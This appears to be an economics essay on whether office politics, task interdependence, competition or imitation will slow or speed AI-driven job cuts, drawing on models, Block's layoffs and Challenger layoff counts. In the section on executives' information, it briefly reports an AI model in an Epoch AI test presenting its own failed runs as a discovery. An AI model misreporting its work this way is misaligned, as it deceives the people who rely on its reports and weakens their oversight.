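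Young women who came of age after the change did better than the operators. They were just as likely to have a job as young women before the change, often as secretaries or in restaurants. The operators' experience suggests that even a slow, well-planned replacement can hurt the people already in the role. That harm does not show up in the overall employment rate of young women.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

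Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AT&T struggled to automate switching because it was linked to the rest of the business, not because it was hard to separate from operators' other duties. Exchanges handed those duties to other workers without much trouble. In many office jobs, however, the tasks within a job are themselves hard to separate.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. In a weak bundle, the firm can give that task to the AI and leave a person with the other. The job becomes narrower, and employment can fall if customers don't buy much more of the product when it gets cheaper. In a strong bundle, splitting the tasks costs too much, so the firm still needs a person to do the whole job, and the AI helps them do it better.

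The condition about customers matters because demand may grow as work becomes cheaper. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work. In May 2026, Fortune reported, he turned to the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that the total effort devoted to it rises. If the accounts team's reports become cheap, the company might want many more of them.

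*Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarizes a July 2026 talk in which Garicano gave three reasons why a job's tasks might stay bundled. People may have to synchronize their actions, knowledge from one task may help with another, or the firm may be able to measure only the combined result. For example, a clerk who reconciles a supplier's account and also phones the supplier learns from the reconciliation what to ask, and from the call why an entry looks odd. If an AI does only the reconciliation, it has to report what it found, and the clerk has to read the report.

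The time needed to explain and coordinate reassigned work determines how many jobs a given saving of time can eliminate. In the accounts team, AI saved each of 20 people six hours out of 40. To cut three positions, the firm has to move 34 hours of work from each, or 102 hours, to the other 17 people, who have exactly 102 free hours between them. This works only if moving the work takes no extra time. If every hour moved requires another hour of explaining and coordinating, the firm can cut only one position. If the clerks can't take over each other's suppliers at all, it can't cut any, although the AI saves just as much time.

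Average exposure doesn't show this difference. Suppose ten clerks only match invoices, which AI can do completely, and ten others do work it can't do at all. Exposure is 50%, and ten jobs are at risk. If all 20 clerks spend half their time on invoices, exposure is again 50%, but the firm has to rearrange every job before it can remove one. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay by the economist Joshua Gans, makes the same point about occupations.

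The evidence on real bundles of tasks is only suggestive. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over similar routine tasks in both jobs, but accounting clerks' wages rose and inventory clerks' wages fell because the remaining tasks differed. Higher wages don't show that firms kept all their accounting clerks, though. *The task is not the job*, in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, uses travel agents as an example because those who survived online booking earn more. As one reader replied, the weakest agents may just have left the profession, which would raise average pay even if no agent earned more than before.

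Translation does not fit the theory well. It looks like a weak bundle, and AI has been good at it for years, yet Garicano told Mounk in an interview that the amount of translation work had not dropped. Something other than bundling must have kept translators employed, perhaps growing demand or customers who want a person to be responsible for the text. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (November 2026) also reported that there was still limited direct evidence of how AI changes the bundles of tasks in real projects.

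### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organizations change how they work. A better model can be released overnight, but staff then have to learn to use it, firms have to reorganize, and institutions have to change their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results.

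A Carnegie Endowment paper on the debate about AI and jobs groups them with the economist Daron Acemoglu as "the patient", as opposed to "the alarmed", who include Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The two camps disagree about when AI will complete many work tasks reliably and how quickly new jobs will appear.

Critics objected that hundreds of millions of people had started using chatbots within a few years, far faster than earlier technologies spread. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a later guide to their essay that access is not the same as adoption. An accountant who asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule has used AI but still closes the books each month the same way as before. They also explained that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable.

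This reply is convincing about chatbots, but less so about an AI that could join a firm like a new employee, learn its procedures and work around its old systems. Late in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Both sides agreed that a sufficiently strong general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, but they disagreed about how likely that was. The forecast of a decades-long delay therefore depends partly on limits to what AI can do. Some of those limits have weakened in 2026, though even the best models were still unreliable at bookkeeping in July.

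### Telling interdependence from politics

The accounts manager's claim that the work is too interconnected to cut anyone could be true, an excuse, or both. The company could find out which by changing one thing at a time.

To test this view, a company could start by offering a manager a bonus for giving up positions, while leaving the software, records and procedures unchanged. If the manager finds three surplus positions within a month, the links between tasks were not what kept them filled. If the manager wants the bonus but still can't run the team with fewer people, those links probably explain why the positions remain. Replacing the manager could also test the view, provided the new manager would benefit from savings.

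The company could also remove the technical obstacle first by putting all supplier records into one format and writing down what only one person knows. Interdependence should then be a weaker reason to keep people. If staff numbers still don't fall, even though the AI does the work well and demand for the team's work hasn't grown, politics becomes the more likely explanation.

Comparing an old firm with a start-up does little to show whether interdependent work or politics causes the delay. A start-up can build its accounts department around AI from the beginning, so it has no old system to replace and no accounts manager with 20 people to protect. If it needs only five people, both views can explain why.

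In many cases, interdependent work and politics cause the delay together. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy writes that rebuilding an organization around a new technology requires changing tasks, job boundaries, pay and reporting lines all at once. People fight over pay and reporting lines. At AT&T, unions contested the loss of operators' jobs before Congress, and regulators had to accept new prices. These political conflicts arose because telephone switching was connected to so much else.

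Interdependence also gives people more power to resist. If purchasing must change its forms before accounts can use AI, the head of purchasing can block a saving that would go to someone else's budget. A clerk can also make the work more interdependent than necessary, for instance by memorizing a supplier's special terms instead of writing them in the file. Garicano thinks that without trust, people will protect this kind of private information. A consultant examining the department would record this as a technical obstacle, even though self-interest created it.

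Some of what looks like politics is useful work. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, Garicano gives the head of engineering at a factory as an example of a job that is hard to automate. This person has to choose machines and staff, but also negotiate the plans with workers and superiors. If a firm removed them because AI could choose the machines, it might find nobody willing to install those machines.

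### Could AI agents avoid the redesign?

AT&T's machine could not process spoken exchange names, so AT&T had to change its telephones, its numbers and its callers' habits. An AI agent can read an invoice in any of four formats, log in to the old accounting system through the same screen as a clerk, and email purchasing when something is missing, so the other departments may not need to change anything. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, this would make *β* smaller, and automating one task alone could then be profitable.

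Agents can also take over several steps in a row, which matters more than it sounds. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a person can check the AI after each step or only at the end of a chain. If instructing and checking the AI takes *t* minutes and the AI completes the steps correctly with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, the expected human time for a chain is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₖ),

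because a failure anywhere means another attempt.

Suppose processing an invoice takes three steps, each of which takes a clerk ten minutes by hand or four minutes to check, and the AI redoes failed work until it passes. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, checking every step takes about 13 minutes, and checking only the last takes 5.5. If it gets each step right only half the time, checking only the last step takes 32 minutes, longer than the 30 minutes needed to do all the work by hand. So an agent could be useless for a whole workflow and then, after a moderate improvement in reliability, take over most of it. The AI's share can even include a step that a person would do faster, if that step falls between two that the AI does well.

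Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, reaches a more mixed conclusion. Automation tends to split a job when the machine has standardized interfaces, because anyone can then operate it. When the machine needs context that a particular employee has, it can widen that employee's job instead. Agents could increase the number of jobs that are split. Another Silicon Continent reader made this objection to Garicano, arguing that a bundle is strong only until its tasks become easy to separate, and that an AI that remembers context between sessions makes this easy.

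Garicano answers that much of what holds an organization together is not on any screen. A supplier that is short of cash may say so to a clerk it trusts but not to an AI agent. Someone has to be liable if a payment goes to the wrong account. Two departments that disagree about who should bear a cost may accept a decision from a person they consider fair but reject the same decision from a machine. Liability is partly a matter of law, as the reader pointed out, and governments can change laws. Suppliers may also come to trust agents, or use agents of their own.

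The objection seems right about a large part of routine office work, where tasks are linked mostly by documents, databases and emails. Delays there could be far shorter than AT&T's once the agents are reliable. The reply is stronger for work that consists of agreements between people, but even there interdependence protects fewer employees than it might seem to. Gans shows that when tasks are bundled, the top job can survive while the less expert role that used to include the automated task disappears. The company might keep the accounts manager, whom the suppliers know and who is responsible for the numbers, but no longer need most of the clerks who prepared them.

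## The view that competition and top executives will force the cuts

A company can keep 20 people in its accounts team for years, because their manager wants them or because the work is hard to rearrange, as long as nothing forces it to save money. That could change if a rival did the same work with 12 people and cut its prices, if a new company entered the market with an accounts team of three, or if the chief executive cut costs without asking the accounts manager. People who expect this kind of pressure mostly accept that managers resist and that reorganization is slow, but they doubt that either can delay the cuts for long once customers and owners want the savings.

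### Amodei's forecast and its revisions

The best-known forecast of this kind is Dario Amodei's. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on May 28, 2025, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The job losses he forecast cover only junior posts, in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting. The five years end in May 2030.

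Amodei repeated the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. He expected AI to be able to do most or all jobs in much less than five years, so the later part of his range allows for slow adoption. He wrote of jobs that AI would "displace" in one passage and of jobs "disrupted" in another. This makes the forecast harder to check, because a disrupted job may still exist.

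In May Amodei emphasized growing demand for the work that AI leaves to people more than he had before. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, but he didn't say what share of jobs could be lost or when.

Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is less alarmed. He wrote in July that AI had not significantly affected the American labor market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. It had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, although hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened. These figures rule out the early end of Amodei's range, which began in May 2026, but not the rest of it, which runs until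 2030.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September, presents three scenarios for the American economy in 2030. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it. In the extreme one, AI does nearly all of these tasks on its own, firms adopt it quickly, and unemployment reaches about 12%. Unemployment therefore reaches Amodei's range of 10% to 20% only in a scenario that leaves out most of the delays that the other views predict.

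Some executives go further than Amodei. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has said AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, according to a summary of Fast Company's *Stop calling it inevitable*. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, predicted in February 2026 that most companies would decide within a year that AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. All three lead companies that sell AI tools, so they benefit if other executives believe them, but they also know better than most people how their own companies use AI.

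### Rivals, start-ups and orders from above

Competition could force the cuts even if nobody in a company wanted them. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million, spends $20 million of it on office salaries and makes a profit of $5 million. A rival with the same finances uses AI to save 40% of its office payroll, which lowers its costs by $8 million. The rival can cut its prices by 4% and, even if it sells no more than before, still earn $9 million. If the company matches that price without cutting staff, its profit falls to $1 million. If the rival cuts prices by 6% and the company matches that too, the company loses $1 million and the rival still earns $7 million.

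The accounts team is too small to create much of this pressure alone, since removing its eight surplus posts would save $460,000 a year, less than half a percent of revenue. Competition therefore doesn't threaten the accounts manager until a rival has shrunk many departments, which means overcoming its own managers' resistance and its own tangled procedures. If every firm in the industry is equally slow to do this, competition won't force any of them to move faster.

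A start-up could break that stalemate because it starts without those obstacles. Amodei argues in his January essay that slow adoption by large companies "merely" buys time. He thinks start-ups will sell them services that make AI easier to adopt and, if that fails, may take their customers. He wrote in June that teams of a few people were already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. If such a business takes customers from the company in the example, the accounts team may shrink because it has fewer invoices to process, without anyone there having to admit that AI could do the work.

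Chief executives don't need to wait for either kind of competitor. Axios reported in 2025 that it had talked to scores of chief executives, and all of them were working out how AI could displace staff at scale. It expected them to stop creating jobs first, then stop filling vacancies, and finally replace people. Axios requires its own managers to explain why AI won't be doing a job before it approves the position.

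A rule like this weakens the accounts manager more than an inquiry into the team would. A vacancy stays empty unless the manager makes a good case for filling it. The director therefore doesn't have to find out which posts are surplus, and the manager can't keep the team at 20 by saying nothing. But the rule takes effect only when somebody leaves.

### What executives can learn without asking a manager

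AI may also weaken middle managers by giving their superiors another way to find out what happens in a department. A finance director could use an AI system with access to the accounts team's emails, ledgers and software logs to learn in an hour how long each reconciliation takes, how often clerks correct the AI and which reports nobody opens.

Dorsey gave a related reason for cutting staff and working with fewer bosses at his own company. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), a Spanish news report, quotes his complaint that the chain of command slowed down information.

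In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model, if AI raises the director's chance of being informed from 20% to 80%, the share of real decisions that the manager makes falls from 72% to 18%. The director would then get 87% of what a fully informed director would get, up from 49%. If the manager responds by trying less hard, and his own chance of being informed falls from 90% to 50%, she still gets 84%, so she loses little from his reduced effort.

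But the 80% is an invented figure, and the AI can only report what the company has recorded. A log may show that a clerk spent 20 minutes on a supplier's account but not that the supplier agreed to wait for payment as a favor to that clerk. Managers and clerks who know that the director reads the records can change what they write down. The AI can also be wrong. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a discovery, and noticing this took someone who understood the experiment. In a company, that person is often the manager.

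Better information can also lead to smaller cuts. A director who planned to cut ten posts might learn from the logs that the team can spare only three.

### Block

On February 26, 2026, Dorsey announced that Block, which owns the payment services Cash App and Square, would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. He wrote that the company was not in trouble and that AI tools let smaller teams do more. He said he was making all the cuts at once because repeated rounds destroy morale, focus and trust.

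Block had already been shrinking for two years. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, says Block employed 13,000 people in late 2023, when Dorsey admitted the company had grown faster than its business. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Block may therefore have had no need for some of the people who left in 2026, even without AI, and observers dispute how much of the cut AI explains.

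By August, Dorsey was recommending the approach to others, saying that Block was developing and releasing products faster with nearly half its staff gone and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

Block's gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.24 billion in the third quarter, and adjusted operating income, which excludes restructuring costs and some other charges, rose 92% to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion.

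A rough calculation supports most of that explanation. Adjusted operating income rose by about $440 million. Gross profit rose by about $580 million, but losses on loans and other transactions grew by about $240 million, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the results. The rise in gross profit, minus the increase in losses, therefore explains about $340 million of the improvement and leaves about $100 million for lower spending. Most of that $100 million probably came from product development, where Block spent $636 million, 11% less than a year earlier, according to another Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026).

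Block itself projects savings of $800 million to $900 million a year from the February cuts, or more than $200 million a quarter. Both figures could be right, because a growing company with 10,000 employees would probably have spent more in 2026 than in 2025. The projected annual savings are about $200,000 for each job removed and would cover Block's restructuring costs of $495 million in about seven months. This helps explain why a chief executive might not wait for departments to volunteer savings.

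On November 4, the day after it published these results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their roles. It hasn't said how many. The notice covered customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations, and it mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" without naming AI. Dorsey had wanted to avoid a second round of cuts. Perhaps the tools had improved since February, or perhaps top executives had missed jobs that only people closer to the work could identify.

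So a chief executive can cut two fifths of a company's staff within months without middle managers stopping it, and the company can keep growing for at least two quarters afterward. But Dorsey co-founded Block and probably had more freedom to act than most chief executives. He also said that business was strong, so this isn't a case of competitors forcing a reluctant firm to cut. It is too early to know whether the growing loan losses are related to the cuts. Block now sells its internal AI tools to other companies, so Dorsey has a commercial reason to describe the reorganization as a success.

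### Why firms might cut more than is good for them

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why the prospect of lost sales would not stop competing firms from replacing their staff, even if they all foresaw it. People who lose their salaries buy less, so if every firm dismisses workers, every firm loses sales. But the firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while the lost sales are spread across every firm in the market.

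In their model, *N* identical firms each choose the share of their workforce to replace with AI, *α*. Each replaced position saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes *ℓ* of spending from the market, where

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

*w* is the wage, *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on the market's products, and *η* is the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace. The firm automates the easiest positions first, and each additional one costs more to integrate. *k* sets how steeply that cost rises.

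A firm that decides alone counts only its own part of the lost spending, *ℓ*/*N*. It goes on replacing people until the next position would save no more than it costs, which happens at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms could agree on a common rate that maximized their total profit, they would count all of the lost spending and stop at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the gap with an AI that costs 30% of the wage, workers who spend half their income in the market, and new income that replaces 30% of lost wages. With a wage of 1, *s* is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and *ℓ* is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35. When there are many firms, *ℓ*/*N* is close to zero, so they automate at a rate of about 0.7/*k*, twice the cooperative rate of 0.35/*k*. A monopolist would choose the cooperative rate because it would bear all the lost sales.

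| Assumptions | Many firms deciding alone | Firms cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 70% | 35% |
| *k* = 2 | 35% | 17.5% |
| *k* = 1, workers spend 5% of income in this market | 70% | 66.5% |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use an integration cost, *k*, to represent the difficulty of integrating AI into the work. Doubling *k* halves the automation rate whether firms compete or cooperate, so competing firms still automate twice as much as they would if they cooperated. Counting office politics as part of *k* is an interpretation, though a natural one, because a manager who demands another quarter of testing makes each position more expensive to replace.

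On that interpretation, politics may harm the firms less than it seems to. With many firms and *k* = 1, firms automate 70% of positions, but lost sales and integration costs cancel the savings, so they are no better off than if they had automated none. The same is true at *k* = 2, where they automate 35%. Resistance that raises *k* from 1 to 2 therefore costs the owners nothing overall, and half as many people lose their jobs. If the resistance only makes firms behave as if *k* were 2, without using up any money, they still automate 35% but have the lower integration costs of *k* = 1, which is the outcome they would have chosen together. However, no single firm benefits from its own managers' resistance, so each still has a reason to overcome it.

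The trap depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half of their income in their own industry, which is true of few industries. If they spend only 5% there, as in the table's last row, the cooperative rate rises from 35% to 66.5% and the trap nearly disappears. The trap is therefore more plausible for the whole economy than for a single industry. But competing firms automate 70% of positions in both cases, because a firm with many rivals ignores the lost spending, however large. The important result for the accounts team is that concern about customers' incomes will not hold a competitive firm back.

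Firms in the model choose only once, all at the same time, so it can show how much they would automate but not whether they would take two years or 20. They also don't compete in the way described earlier. In the basic version, they all produce the same amount and sell it at the same price, so no firm loses customers by automating too little. The model therefore supports the part of the view that says firms won't hold back for the common good, but it doesn't show how quickly a firm that lags behind its rivals will suffer for it.

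### What happens when outside pressure weakens

In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. If the threat of a takeover had been keeping managers from wasting money, waste should have increased afterward.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, compared factories whose parent companies came under state anti-takeover laws with factories whose parents did not. They could compare factories in the same state because a company falls under the takeover law of the state where it is incorporated, which often isn't where its factories are. Under the laws, wages rose, especially for white-collar workers, while productivity and profits fell. Companies closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones.

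That last result doesn't fit empire building, which predicts more expansion when owners have less control. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that many managers prefer a quiet life. Such a manager avoids closing a factory or dismissing eight colleagues but doesn't fight for a bigger staff either. In the accounts team, a manager like this might resist dismissals but accept that nobody replaces the people who retire.

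Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, used the same kind of law to test competition. After the laws passed, companies in industries with little competition became less profitable, and their wages and overhead costs rose. Companies in competitive industries showed no significant change. Competition apparently kept managers frugal even without the threat of a takeover.

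This is the best evidence for the view, because it shows that outside pressure limits what firms spend on staff and overheads. It also suggests that surplus posts would last longest in firms with few competitors and managers whom the owners can't easily remove. Hospitals, universities and government offices often face even less of this pressure, and they employ many office workers. But the two studies concern how much firms spent running technology they already had. They don't show how fast competition makes a firm adopt something new, and a firm facing competition still has to rearrange its work to use AI.

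Large companies have also removed managers before. Rajan and Wulf (2003), in *The Flattening Firm*, followed more than 300 large American companies between 1986 and 1998. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from 4.4 to 8.2, and the number of positions between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by more than a quarter. About 20% fewer companies had a chief operating officer, whose position was usually between the chief executive and the rest of the company. The average company was 85 years old and had about 47,500 employees, so young companies like Block are not the only ones that have done this.

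Rajan and Wulf suggest three explanations: stronger competition, owners who forced chief executives to remove layers left over from earlier empire building, and information technology that let one person oversee more people. They did not test which was right. The first two would support the view that outside pressure eventually forces companies to make cuts, and the third would support the argument that AI lets executives do without middle managers.

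The change was slow, though, with chief executives gaining about one direct report every three years. The study also covers only the top of the hierarchy, where a company might remove a handful of posts, and doesn't show whether the accounts department shrank. The division heads who moved closer to the chief executive gained authority and earned more, so chief executives did not use their wider reach to make every decision themselves. If AI flattens companies in the same way, they might remove the accounts manager's boss and give the accounts manager more power.

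### How quickly new firms replace old ones

Start-ups may be free of office politics, but they usually take a long time to affect the whole economy. *Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2013) found that firms in their first year account for only about 3% of American private employment. About 40% of the jobs that start-ups create disappear within five years because the firms close.

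If new firms took 3% of the old firms' remaining business each year and never lost it again, they would need about 23 years to take half. To do it in five years, they would have to take about 13% a year, more than four times as much. Employment is an imperfect measure here, because a start-up built around AI could win many customers with very few staff. But the calculation also leaves out new firms that fail, and long contracts or the trouble of moving data often give customers reason to stay with an old supplier.

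However, a start-up can replace a company's accounts team without replacing the whole company, by offering to do the bookkeeping for a fixed fee with AI and a few accountants. Only the finance director has to agree, and once she has a quote, she no longer has to rely on the accounts manager to tell her what the work should cost. If this kind of service works, start-ups could reduce office employment much faster than they displace established firms. The start-up would still need the employees it is about to replace to explain details such as which customer gets 60 days to pay.

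## The view that firms copy one another's cuts before AI can do the work

The accounts team could shrink even if no rival had cut its prices and no start-up had offered to do the bookkeeping. Suppose the finance director reads that three competitors have reduced their finance staff because of AI. Her board asks what she is doing about it, and she cuts five posts before anyone has tested the software on a month-end close. People who expect this to be common think office politics can speed up cuts as well as delay them.

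### Why firms in the same field become alike

In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that once organizations form a recognizable field, managers who each act rationally paradoxically make their organizations increasingly similar by trying to change them. They call this institutional isomorphism and trace it to three kinds of pressure.

Coercive pressure comes from those a firm depends on. If its main lender wants to see an AI savings plan before renewing a loan, the finance director has to write one whether or not she believes it will work.

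Mimetic pressure, the pressure to copy other firms, comes from uncertainty. A director who can't tell what AI will do to her department copies a company she considers successful, such as Block, whose chief executive has recommended its reorganization to others. *The Copycat Economy*, an essay in the newsletter Untangled, applies this idea to generative AI and attributes the rush to adopt it mostly to fear of falling behind. It cites poor returns and falling use among large companies, but the same results would follow if each firm had overestimated AI on its own.

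Normative pressure comes from shared training and professional networks. Finance directors read the same consultants and go to the same conferences, where they learn what a modern finance department should look like. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, described in Tech.co's *Study*, 99% of chief executives were preparing for AI to reduce their staff at least somewhat within two years. Their companies can't all have tested AI and reached the same result, so the chief executives probably agree partly because they share an idea of what they should be planning.

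Imitation is easy to confuse with competition, because in both cases a firm cuts jobs after its rivals do. A firm responding to competition cuts jobs because a rival has lowered prices or taken customers from it, while an imitator responds to the rival's announcement of job cuts, often before anyone knows whether those cuts worked.

Copying a rival's cut can be reasonable, since the cut is some evidence that AI can do the work. Suppose a director thinks there is a 30% chance that it can, and that a rival would announce cuts 80% of the time if AI worked and 60% of the time if it didn't, because investors like to hear about AI either way. One announcement should raise her estimate only to 36%. Five independent announcements should raise it to 64%. But if four of the five rivals merely copied the first, their announcements add no evidence, and her estimate should still be 36%. A director who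 can't tell copies from independent decisions will be too confident, and her own cut will look like further evidence to the next company.

Executives also have personal reasons to copy other firms' cuts. Half of the 604 chief executives surveyed by Boston Consulting Group believed that keeping their jobs depended on getting AI right by 2026, according to Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*. A chief executive who cuts staff too early can point out that the whole industry made the same mistake, an excuse that isn't available to one who wrongly keeps staff while others cut.

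### Adopting AI for show

The finance director can satisfy the lender and the board more easily by buying the software, appointing someone to lead an AI program, and letting the accounts team work as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, called it decoupling when an organization builds a gap between its formal structure and its daily work.

Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that people come to accept certain professions, programs and technologies as the proper way to run an organization, whether or not they are efficient. They called these beliefs myths, though such a myth can be true. An organization that follows them gains legitimacy, which makes it easier to borrow money and defend itself when things go wrong. For example, a company may pay for econometric analyses that nobody reads or believes, because managers whose plans fail can then show that they followed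 prudent procedures. An AI strategy can serve the same purpose.

Employees, like firms, can appear to adopt AI without changing how they work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) mentions that workers at Amazon gamed an internal leaderboard of AI use. Their managers could see plenty of activity but could tell little from it about how much work AI was doing.

Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to do less for show when outsiders can easily judge their output, because success then tends to depend on efficiency. If the same holds within a company, AI for show should be more common in strategy or training departments than in invoice processing, where suppliers complain if they aren't paid. Imitation can also create office jobs as well as remove them. In Meyer and Rowan's theory, organizations grew by adding personnel departments and research units because proper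 firms had them. Firms may now add AI committees, and people to staff them, for the same reason.

A theory that predicts both hasty cuts and empty adoption is hard to refute, unless one specifies beforehand how to tell them apart.

| What happened | AI in daily work | Staff | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Does work that people did | Fewer | Output holds up |
| Hasty cut | Too unreliable to fill the gap | Fewer | Backlogs, overtime, contractors or rehiring |
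| Adoption for show | Little used, despite the licenses | Unchanged | Work goes on as before |
| Ordinary cut blamed on AI | Makes little difference | Fewer | Output follows demand |

Whether a firm cuts jobs or only announces a plan and buys software may depend on what the people it wants to satisfy can check. A lender can't easily find out how often clerks use an AI tool, so the plan and the software contract may be enough. But a board can count the people on the payroll, and if it asks for a smaller finance department, the director can't satisfy it for long without removing somebody.

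### How downsizing spread before AI

Large American companies began adopting downsizing programs in the 1980s, and many continued when business was good. Art Budros (1997), in *The New Capitalism and Organizational Rationality*, examined when some of the largest adopted these programs between 1979 and 1994. He concluded that the companies responded to what other firms had done as well as to economic pressure.

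Japan is a harder test, because large Japanese firms had promised their core employees a job until retirement, and breaking that promise damaged a company's reputation. In *Safety in Numbers* (2001), Christina Ahmadjian and Patricia Robinson followed Japanese listed companies from 1990 to 1997, after the country's stock and property bubble had burst. Economic trouble started the downsizing, but social pressure affected which firms cut jobs first. Firms that were large, old, well regarded or high-paying held out at first, as did those with no foreign owners. These differences shrank as more companies cut staff. Ahmadjian and Robinson argue that this happened because companies were less likely to attract notice or criticism when many others were also cutting jobs.

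This effect is difficult to separate from the slump. A respected firm that cut jobs in 1997 had seen more companies do it than one that cut in 1991, but it had also been through six more years of a weak economy. Still, this explanation is more specific than the idea that executives follow fashion. The Japanese firms already had financial reasons to cut, and other firms' cuts lowered the penalty for doing so. If AI cuts spread in this way, the firms that care least about criticism will mostly cut first, and the rest will follow sooner than their own results with AI would justify. But the process took years in both countries.

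### What employers announced in 2026

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, and 692,510 in the first 11 months of the year, down 41% from a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed to AI 20,992 of November's cuts and 142,393, or 21%, of those in the first 11 months (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The 11-month total attributed to AI was up 160% from the same period of 2025.

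Most of the 41% fall has nothing to do with office automation, so it doesn't show that AI is doing little. Government job cuts fell by 92% to 23,794, so they must have been around 300,000 in the same months of 2025, and that drop alone accounts for more than half of the decline. Retail and warehousing explain much of the rest. Cuts rose in some industries that employ many office workers, by 16% in technology, 133% in insurance and 254% in financial technology.

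The monthly pattern is erratic. The table's AI figures come from CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* for April, CME Group (2026) for May and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for June. The figures for the other periods before November are differences between Challenger's running totals.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
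| January to March | 217,362 | 27,645 | 13% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI fell between July and August, although AI did not become less capable. A few large announcements, and the reasons those employers choose to give, can move the count by tens of thousands, so neither that fall nor November's jump is good evidence of a trend in AI replacing workers.

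The count can be too high or too low. It relies on employers' own explanations. According to CME Group (2025), it also doesn't separate cuts planned for next month from cuts planned for later years, or dismissals from posts left empty when people leave. CME Group adds that announced cuts can include vacancies and abandoned hiring plans, and that employers may never carry them out. But the count leaves out jobs that firms eliminate in small batches over a longer period. If the accounts manager quietly failed to replace three clerks over two years, those jobs would not appear in it.

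Procter & Gamble, a consumer products company based in Ohio, shows how much the timing matters. In November it said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, with the help of automation. Blumenfeld doesn't say how many jobs that is, but the plan probably accounts for most of the cuts announced in Ohio, which rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier, and most of the 16,807 announced by consumer products companies, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. It may also account for most of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI.

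If so, much of November's jump consists of jobs that will disappear over four years. A cut of 20% to 30% by the end of 2030 means shrinking by 5% to 9% a year. If that many employees leave each year anyway, the company could reach its target without dismissing anyone. Product supply also includes making and shipping goods, which is mostly not office work. A cut this gradual leaves the company plenty of time to see whether the automation works, so it is hardly hasty, even if imitation influenced the decision to publicize it.

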